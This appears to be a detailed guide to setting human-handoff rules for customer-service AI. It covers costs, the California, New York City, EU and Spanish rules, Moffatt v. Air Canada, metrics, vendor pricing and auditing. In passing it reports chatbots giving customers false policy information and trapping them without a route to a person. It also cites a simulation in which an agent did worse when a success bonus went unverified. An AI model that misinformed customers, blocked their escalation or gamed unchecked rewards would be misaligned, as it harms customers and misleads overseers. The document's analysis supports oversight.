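As a third remedy, the researchers modeled giving customers a 10% shorter wait for a person if the chatbot had failed them. At its most effective, this cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on how often the chatbot succeeded. Combining all three remedies saved up to 19.7%. The researchers calculated these savings from participants' choices, and no company has shown that it can achieve them.

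Suppose a customer has to wait 13 minutes for a person, who then needs ten minutes to help. If the AI takes two minutes and solves 80% of problems, trying it first takes an average of 2 + 0.2 × 23 = 6.6 minutes. The shop could easily display these average times, with "about 7 minutes" next to the AI and "about 23 minutes" next to a person. Because an average can hide the outcome people fear most, the shop should add that one in five customers who try the AI first will need 25 minutes.

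### What customers say they want

In Gartner's 2026 customer survey, 50% of respondents found service easier when companies used generative AI, and 87% considered it essential that those companies offer a way to reach a person (Davison, 2026, *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human*).

Calling an option essential in a survey takes no effort, and many of the 87% might rarely use it. The experiments are better evidence of what people do, because participants had to spend time on their choices. Consistent with the experiments, customers who were unwilling to use AI most often told Gartner that being able to switch to a person might change their minds. If people avoid chatbots mainly because they fear getting stuck, an easy way to reach a person could make more of them willing to try the AI.

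Gartner analyst Eric Keller advises companies not to make AI a mandatory first step for every issue. He warns that customers who have to go through several failed attempts before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again.

### Whether the human option should always be visible

A permanent "Talk to a person" button protects customers whose problem the AI doesn't recognize. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, describes a pharmacy customer who spent more than four minutes yelling at an AI phone system just to leave a message, when a voicemail inbox would have satisfied them. Brinsa adds that people with little free time give up first, so a hard-to-find exit from the AI hurts them most.

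The argument against a button for reaching a person is that it attracts questions the AI could have resolved. In Intercom's experience, most customers accept a handoff when offered one, even when the AI could have helped, which supports this concern. The extra questions also lengthen the wait for customers who need a person.

Suppose the button leads 5% of the 8,000 customers whom the shop's AI would answer to choose staff instead. The 400 extra handoffs cost $2,000 a day. Each wrong answer they prevent saves $50, so the button pays for itself if at least 40 of those customers would otherwise have received one. If customers pressed it at random, only 14 would have. They therefore have to be about three times as good as chance at telling when the AI will fail them. (The 5% is invented.)

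A customer who presses the button after two useless replies probably meets that standard, but one who presses it before typing anything may not. The button also doesn't help a customer who believes a wrong answer, so the shop still needs its confidence threshold.

Staff capacity is a more serious problem than the $2,000. The forty staff already have 2,000 handoffs, and the extra 400 would fill all their time, so waits would keep growing. The shop could keep the button visible and show the expected wait beside it. Some customers would then choose the AI because it is faster, while those it can't help could still reach a person.

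The researchers suggest moving customers up the line if they tried the AI first. This is harder to justify as a rule for everyone. People who can't use a chatbot, perhaps because of a disability, would wait longer than those who can. The shop could avoid this by giving people who can't use the chatbot the same priority as those who tried it.

### California's 15-minute limit

From January 1, 2027, people in California will have the right to speak to a human customer service agent. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that a business must meet the request within 15 minutes or schedule the conversation within one business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) similarly describes a choice between trying to reach a person within 15 minutes and calling back.

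To comply, a handoff rule has to make the system detect a request for a person, start a timer and book a callback if nobody will be free in time. The time runs from the request, so every further attempt by the AI uses up part of it. A "don't escalate" setting that kept the customer with the AI would be unlawful. Requests at night are easier to handle because the shop can schedule them for the next business day.

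An average wait below 15 minutes isn't enough. The table uses the shop's 2,000 handoffs a day and the same assumptions as the earlier waiting times.

| Staff | Average wait | Customers who wait more than 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 2 minutes | 1% |
| 35 | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 34 | 13 minutes | 32% |

With 34 staff, the average looks acceptable, but nearly a third of customers would need a callback. The shop could instead put customers who asked for a person ahead of those whose questions the AI deferred. If 400 of the 2,000 had asked, they would wait about 20 seconds on average, and the other 1,600 about 16 minutes. But once customers learn that asking gets them served sooner, more will ask.

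### New York City's proposed rule

On October 20, 2026, New York City's consumer protection agency proposed a rule on automated customer service. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city if technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that companies that fail to disclose the automation clearly at the start would be committing a deceptive trade practice, even if it is only an ordinary phone menu.

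According to Brinsa, New York City's draft rule would presume that a business offering no route to a person was breaking the rule, but the business could try to prove otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). News reports are less detailed and make the duty sound stricter. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes a requirement to connect people to a human agent quickly if a chatbot can't fulfill their request.

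The standard way to reach a person is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in line and gives an estimated wait. If no one is available or the line is unreasonably long, the business can offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address or a callback within a stated time.

Some of the handoff designs described earlier would need changes. Code that transfers a customer only after a second request doesn't let them reach a person in one step, and neither does an AI that responds to "agent" by trying one more fix. The shop could keep that extra attempt if it also showed a button that immediately put the customer in line for a person.

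The draft would also require companies to avoid repeatedly sending customers to menus that don't address their problem, or responding with irrelevant or incorrect information. A company whose AI answered too many questions wrongly could therefore break the rules even if customers could easily see how to reach a person. At least once a year, businesses would have to count the interactions resolved without a transfer and those involving customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours, so the software would need to keep records of both.

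Sundaram lists fines of $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. Businesses would also owe restitution to the customers they harmed, according to Brinsa. At $5 per handoff, ignoring requests for a person would cost the shop more than honoring them if more than one in 700 ignored requests led to a $3,500 fine.

The city's case for the rule rests partly on advocacy research by Protect Borrowers and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). The city also cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers who used a chatbot resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Chatbots have improved since then, though many billing disputes still need someone with the authority to reverse a charge.

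The agency scheduled a public hearing for November 19 and promised companies a transition period after the rule takes effect. The mayor's office calls the proposal the first of its kind in the country, but California's right will probably apply sooner.

### The European Union and Spain

European Union law gives customers no general right to reach a person in customer service. The closest duty is in Article 6(1)(c) of the Consumer Rights Directive, which requires online sellers to give consumers contact details before they buy, so that they can contact the seller quickly and communicate efficiently.

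The Court of Justice interpreted this duty in 2019, in a German consumer association's case against Amazon for not displaying a phone number. Unless' *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?* explains that the Court decided sellers didn't always have to provide one. Online chat or a callback could be enough if customers could easily find it, reach the seller quickly and communicate efficiently.

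The AI support software vendor Unless concludes that a chatbot can meet this test as long as customers have a way past it. That is a sensible reading, since a customer stuck with an AI that can't solve their problem isn't communicating efficiently. But the case was about phone numbers, and the Court didn't decide whether an AI without a handoff would pass.

The Court relied on wording that required a phone number and email address only "where available", but Directive 2019/2161 has since removed those words. Since May 2022, sellers have had to provide both. A shop that sells in the EU therefore can't list its chatbot as the only contact. Its handoff rule should include a clear route from the chat to staff, and the shop should measure how long replies take.

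The European Commission expected to propose a Digital Fairness Act late in 2026 but had not published it by mid-October, according to Unless. The Commission had noted in its review that consumers have no cross-sector right to demand a person.

Spain's Law 10/2025, passed in December 2025, prohibits large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications from using automated systems as their only form of customer service. Their handoff rules therefore have to transfer customers who ask for a person. The law gives these companies a year to adapt.

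### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Access to a person doesn't help much if the customer has no reason to doubt the AI. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver. According to the airline's chatbot, a customer who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer was wrong because the airline didn't accept applications after travel.

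*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, records that Moffatt also phoned the airline that day. The representative gave an approximate fare of $380 each way (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). Nothing in the evidence suggests that they discussed the more important question of applying later, which the chatbot had apparently already answered.

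Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the issue so that the airline could update the chatbot. The airline still didn't pay the refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is his description of the argument, not the airline's wording. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

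The claim was negligent misrepresentation, meaning that a business carelessly gave false information and the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.

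Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the award to $812.02. The two ticket prices add up to $10 more than the total Rivers used, so the damages appear to be $10 too low.

### How far the decision reaches

*Moffatt* is widely cited, but it has little weight as precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it low-level and rather superficial in its analysis. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on its contract terms without submitting them and gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. A company that could show careful testing or a valid contract term might do better.

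Companies' basic liability for what their chatbots say is less likely to change. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which already made companies liable for their preprogrammed tools. Brinsa reports that three New York City agencies took the same position in September 2026, stating that a business can't escape responsibility for a deceptive claim "because it was generated by a chatbot". The proposed rule would extend this to every law the consumer agency enforces, so relying on technology would never be a defense.

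For a handoff rule, liability raises the error cost of answers that promise money. Suppose a wrong answer about a refund is worth $650 to a customer, and half of the affected customers insist on payment. The error then costs $325 on average, and at $5 per handoff the threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.985. By the same calculation, an error about a $60 kettle costs $30, which the shop's $50 average already covers.

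A chatbot's answer needs checking even when it links to the right page. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt an answer that contradicted the policy it linked to. Checking the answer against a help article, which also guards against invented policies like Cursor's, could have caught the mistake before Moffatt saw it.

The staff who take over also need authority to resolve the complaint. Air Canada's representative recognized the error but, according to the airline, offered a $200 coupon, and the dispute lasted another year. If the shop's staff could honor a mistaken promise up to a set amount, a customer like Moffatt would have no reason to go to a tribunal.

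## Measuring and adjusting the rule

Air Canada learned of its chatbot's error because Moffatt applied for the refund and kept pressing for it. A customer who gives up sooner can look like a success in the figures support teams usually watch.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection rate | Contacts that never reach staff | Rises when people can't find a way to reach staff |
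| Resolution rate | Conversations the AI gets credit for settling | Depends on who defines "settled" |
| Escalation rate | AI conversations that go to staff | Doesn't show whether the right ones went |
| Satisfaction | Ratings from customers, or from software that reads the conversation | Few customers give ratings, and software may treat silence as contentment |
| Recontact rate | Customers who return with the same problem within a set time | Misses people who give up, switch channels or return later |

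Suppose a customer's coffee machine leaks. The shop's AI tells her to descale it, which she did yesterday. She closes the chat and buys her next machine elsewhere. The chat never reached staff, so the deflection rate rises and the escalation rate falls. She asked for nothing more, so the chat counts as resolved by the AI. She leaves no rating and never contacts the shop again. None of the five measures gets worse, although the shop has lost a customer.

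A customer who got an answer and a customer who couldn't get through "leave the same trace" in a deflection rate, according to Unless. If the shop hid its "Talk to a person" button and 200 customers a day gave up instead of reaching staff, deflection would rise from 80% to 82%. The shop would save $1,000 a day on handoffs but lose $10,000 a day if each lost customer was worth $50.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026) examines call centers for SNAP, the US food assistance program, where callers abandoned 54.5% of calls on average. People who hang up may have to call again if they still need food assistance, but the standard queueing model treats them as gone for good, so abandonment appears to relieve an overloaded system.

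Software-generated satisfaction scores need particular care. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes a rubric that counts a customer as satisfied if she sounds neutral and doesn't object at the end of the call. Atreya and colleagues compared yes-or-no ratings from GPT-4.1 with those of bank experts. The two agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

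Recontact is harder to inflate, but it can't replace the other measures. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports that in the chats Taobao's AI finished alone, recontact barely changed while ratings fell sharply. Recontact counts also miss customers who come back after the time limit. If the AI wrongly tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a kettle, she may not come back until day 20, after a seven-day count has closed.

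Some organizations expand their chat services without reliable figures. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reports that the IRS, the US tax agency, added chatbots in December 2021. According to MeriTalk, the audit concluded that managers hadn't done enough to evaluate chat in the department that collects overdue taxes. FedScoop adds that the auditors thought the service was good, but that the agency's statistical reports were inconsistent. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, has recommended measuring whether bots resolve taxpayers' problems. It also suggests collecting feedback from people who were disconnected.

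### Paying per resolution

The definition of a resolution also matters when a company pays for each one. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* says that Intercom charges $0.99 when a customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for more. The second case, called an "assumed resolution", explicitly includes a frustrated customer who leaves. When Fin runs on another company's support software, a resolution is assumed after 24 hours of silence, according to Fin's pricing page. The shop would therefore pay $0.99 for the customer with the leaking coffee machine, but would have paid nothing if Fin had noticed her frustration and handed her to staff.

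A conversation can count as resolved even when the customer has asked for a person. Some businesses have Intercom's Fin collect information before a transfer, and if the customer stops replying at that point, Intercom charges for a resolution. But elsewhere on the same page, Intercom promises that a business pays nothing if the customer explicitly asks for a person at any point.

The fee gives the shop and its vendor, Intercom, opposite interests in doubtful cases. If the shop pays $0.99 for every AI answer, its threshold rises from 0.90 to 0.92. Answering a question in the 92% band then costs $4.99, just under the $5 cost of a handoff. Intercom would earn up to $990 more a day if Fin also answered the 1,000 questions in the 80% band, but those answers would cost the shop $5,000 a day more than handoffs, even before the fee.

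Some of Intercom's terms weaken this incentive. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't charge when a customer ignores a clarifying question. It does charge for handoffs that a business has planned as the last step of a procedure, which it presents as a way to include a person where compliance requires one. It still earns nothing from other handoffs. None of this is evidence that Intercom withholds handoffs, and it would risk losing clients if it did.

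Zendesk, a competitor, has used a stricter definition since May 2026. A conversation counts against a client's allowance only if the customer stays quiet for 72 hours and a language model then judges from the text that the AI solved the problem. Otherwise the conversation is labelled "contained" and uses none of the allowance. Conversations that the AI hands off to staff don't use the allowance either. This definition should exclude many customers who give up, but a model that reads only the text may accept a wrong answer that the customer believed.

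*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that paying by the token can reward wordiness, and that a flat subscription can reward cheaper, worse work. Payment for results works only if someone checks the results. In a simulation in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), an AI agent's true success rate was about 54% when it was offered a bonus for success that nobody verified. Verifying every task raised the rate to 63%, but used so many resources that the return on them fell by more than a quarter. *Teaming Up with AI* favors adaptive inspection, in which a first check determines whether a closer one is worthwhile.

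### Which handoffs were needed

Intercom's *Optimizing Fin AI Agent for customer escalation and interaction* recommends tracking the number and percentage of conversations that Fin passes to staff, and gives advice on reducing unnecessary handoffs. Neither figure shows how many handoffs were unnecessary or how many necessary ones Fin failed to make.

The shop needs two other figures for that. Precision is the share of handoffs that were needed, and recall is the share of needed handoffs that the AI made. For simplicity, the table counts a handoff as needed only if the AI's answer would have been wrong.

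| Bands the AI hands off | Handoffs | Share that were needed | Share of needed handoffs made | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 1,000 | 50% | 51% | $29,000 |
| 80% and below | 2,000 | 35% | 71% | $24,000 |
| 92% and below | 4,000 | 22% | 88% | $26,000 |

A rule that picked 2,000 questions at random would have the same 20% escalation rate as the second row. But only 196 of its handoffs would be needed, and it would miss 80% of the AI's errors.

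At the shop's prices, a handoff is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 10%, so a good rule can send staff many questions that the AI would have answered correctly, such as the 1,300 in the second row. A manager who aimed for a high share of handoffs to be needed would hand off too few questions.

Combining the two figures can also mislead. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when to ask a person for help, uses their harmonic mean, which penalizes both an agent that asks about everything and one that never asks. But the harmonic mean doesn't account for prices. It is 0.51 for the first row of the table and 0.47 for the second, so a shop that maximized it would choose the first row and pay $5,000 a day too much.

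### Turning a written policy into separate checks

To calculate the pair, someone has to judge which handoffs were needed. *SCOPE* checks separately whether a handoff was warranted and whether it happened, which can automate part of this work. Its test policy requires a handoff when a customer raises the same unresolved request at least three times. A message doesn't count if it adds information that changes the situation. The 286 test conversations included 69 missed handoffs and 70 needless ones.

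Splitting the policy from one prompt into separate checks raised the share of conversations that the small model GPT-5.4-nano judged correctly from 56% to 82%. Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 69% to 95%. Another automated method, which lets the model reason between steps, did slightly better than *SCOPE* with two of the three models in the main test, but *SCOPE*'s checks are cheap enough to run on every conversation. With them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 91%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, given the whole policy, reached 78% at about 46 times the cost.

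The wording of each question matters. In one test conversation, a customer asks for a refund on a blender that hasn't arrived. He then reports that the tracking now shows a signed delivery, and asks twice more. An early version of the program counted three repeated requests and recorded a missed handoff. Under the policy, the second message changed the issue from a late parcel to a disputed delivery, so it didn't count as a repeat and no handoff was due.

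That customer may well have needed a person anyway. *SCOPE* checks whether the AI followed the policy, not whether the policy is good, and a customer who gives up after two attempts never reaches the policy's limit. The shop should store both answers as well as the final verdict, which doesn't distinguish missed handoffs from needless ones. Staff should also read a sample of the flagged conversations, because a checker that is right 91% of the time would misjudge about 900 of 10,000 conversations a day.

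### Errors that nobody sees

Each decision to answer or defer also determines what staff can learn. They see the questions the AI passes on, but hear about its wrong answers only when someone complains. For deferred questions, they learn the right answer but not whether the AI would have given it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes the selective labels problem using the example of card fraud, where a bank can find out that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approved the purchase. In customer support, Saketos and colleagues get their labels from questions deferred to an expert, by comparing the AI's unsent answer with the expert's.

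Complaint counts are a poor substitute for measuring errors directly. If one in ten customers with a wrong answer complains, the shop's 280 daily errors produce 28 complaints a day. A fall to 20 might mean the AI has improved, or that its mistakes have become more convincing. Drug regulators face a similar problem, and their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

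### How many answers to audit

The most direct remedy is to have staff check a random sample of answered questions. Intercom lets businesses list every conversation they paid for, so the shop can easily search that list for assumed resolutions that didn't solve the customer's problem.

Suppose the shop wants to show that the AI is wrong on fewer than 0.5% of questions about opening hours. If the true error rate were exactly 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors in n random answers would be 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 598. So if staff check about 600 random answers and find no errors, the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%. A shortcut, the rule of three, puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n checks with no errors.

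At three minutes each, 600 checks cost $900. If they turn up one error, the number required rises to about 950. Even an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 answers has only a 55% chance of getting through 600 checks without an error. If the checkers notice only 80% of errors, the shop needs about 750 clean checks.

An audit sample covers only the kind of question it came from. If staff drew 600 answers from all subjects and only three were about heaters, the audit would show almost nothing about heaters.

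### Checking widely read answers more often

An error on a forum can mislead many people, so staff who audit answers purely at random spend too much time on threads that few people read. In an example with 100 AI answers on the shop's forum, 90 have 20 other readers each and ten have 1,820 each, so the ten busy threads have 91% of the readers. If staff can check 20 answers, a random sample will include only two busy threads on average. Checking all ten busy threads and ten random quiet ones covers 92% of the readers.

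The shop then has to correct for the uneven sampling. Each quiet thread had a one-in-nine chance of selection, so an error found there counts as nine. If the only error is in a quiet thread, the shop would estimate that 9% of the answers are wrong but that fewer than 1% of readers saw a wrong one. The first figure helps set the threshold, and the second measures exposure. Staff should check busy threads early, since a correction does little for people who have already read the answer and left. They should give the same priority to a stored answer that goes to many private customers.

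*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of weighting to adjust a threshold continuously. People review every answer below the threshold and a random share of those above it. With 5% spot checks, the shop would review 400 of its 8,000 AI answers a day and find about 14 errors, each counted as 20.

The method limits the share of the AI's errors that escape review. At present, 280 of the shop's 980 errors (29%) escape. If the shop wanted no more than 20%, an error found in a spot check would raise the threshold. An error found below the threshold would lower it slightly, because review would be catching a larger share of the total.

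Gibbs and colleagues prove that the long-run share settles at the target even if the confidence scores are poor, as long as errors keep occurring in significant numbers, though poor scores lead to more reviews. The method also works in batches, so staff could do a day's checks together. In tests on safety screening, text annotation and image labeling, the share generally stayed close to the target but was sometimes slightly above it. The proof assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. The target also takes no account of costs, so the shop would still have to work out whether 20% is worth paying for.

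### Shadow answers and small trials

Audits can't show how the AI would have done on deferred questions. To find out, the shop can have the AI write a shadow answer, which nobody sends, and compare it with the staff reply. Staff should write their reply first, so that the AI's version doesn't influence them. If shadow answers in the 80% band were right 93% of the time, the AI could start answering those questions.

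Together, audits and shadow answers provide both missing figures. Suppose shadow answers show that the AI would have been wrong on 700 of the 2,000 deferred questions, and an audit of 600 sent answers finds 21 errors. The AI then makes about 280 errors a day on the questions it answers, so it hands off about 71% of the questions it would get wrong. Because the audit is small, the true figure could be from about 62% to 80%.

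Shadow answers work less well once a conversation is under way, because the customer would have responded differently to a different reply. They also can't show how much an error costs, but a small randomized trial can. Each day the shop could have the AI answer 50 randomly chosen questions from the 80% band and hand off 100 from the 92% band, then compare refunds, repeat contacts and later purchases with those of similar customers under the normal rule. At the shop's prices, this would cost about $350 a day. The trial should exclude questions about danger, fraud and anything else that must go to a person.

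After 60 days, the trial would include 3,000 answers in the 80% band. If 10% of customers normally came back with the same problem, that would probably be enough to detect a rise of 1.6 percentage points. The effect on later purchases varies more between customers and would take longer to measure.

### New products, policies and models

An audit result applies only to the questions and the AI system at the time of the audit. When a new coffee machine comes out, customers ask questions that no help article covers, so the AI should only draft replies about it until staff have checked enough of those drafts.

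In the earlier example of the outdated returns articles, errors rose from 280 to 625 a day. If staff checked 100 random answers daily and investigated whenever they found eight or more errors, they would raise a false alarm about once every six weeks and take two days on average to notice the change. Each of those days costs the shop an extra $17,250. Checking 20 answers from the affected band on the morning of the change would be much faster, since about three would be wrong instead of fewer than one. The shop should schedule extra checks for every policy change in addition to the daily audit.

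According to OpenAI, Zendesk can evaluate, test and deploy a new model in under 24 hours. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, even two models from the GPT-5 family differed widely in how readily they escalated, so an update could change how often the AI hands off even if nobody edits the rule. The company should ask its vendor for notice of model changes, run a fixed set of checked questions on the new model, and move only a small share of customers to it at first. If the results differ from the old model's, the company needs to recalibrate the cutoff.

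A vendor can also change what it counts as a resolution. Resolution rates from before and after Zendesk introduced its new tiers may not be comparable, even if customers received the same service.

### Withdrawing a wrong answer

When an audit finds a serious error, other customers have probably received the same answer. Take the false warranty terms that the AI repeated to 20 private customers a day for a month. The shop could respond in this order:

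1. Stop the AI from answering warranty questions and send them to staff.
2. Correct the help article and any stored answers, then ask the AI the question many times in different words, since its answers may vary as those of New York's chatbot did.
3. Search the transcripts for everyone who received the false terms, starting from the date the error entered the article. This requires keeping transcripts long enough.
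4. Contact those customers in order of possible harm. For a dangerous product, staff should phone. For the warranty, a message is enough if it states what was wrong, gives the correct terms and offers a direct route to a person.
5. Decide which promises to honor, and give staff the authority to pay without a second dispute.
6. On the forum, put the correction at the top of the original answer, mark it as edited and notify everyone who replied.
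7. Add the question to the fixed test set, and find out why the rule let the answer through before changing the threshold. A stricter cutoff wouldn't have caught an error that came from the article.

In this case the shop would write to 600 people. If a fifth of them replied, staff would have 120 more questions, which would cost $600 to answer and could lengthen the queue if they all arrived at lunchtime. The shop can send the less urgent messages in batches over several days. If it sends them in the original conversations, staff who handle the replies will see what the AI promised.
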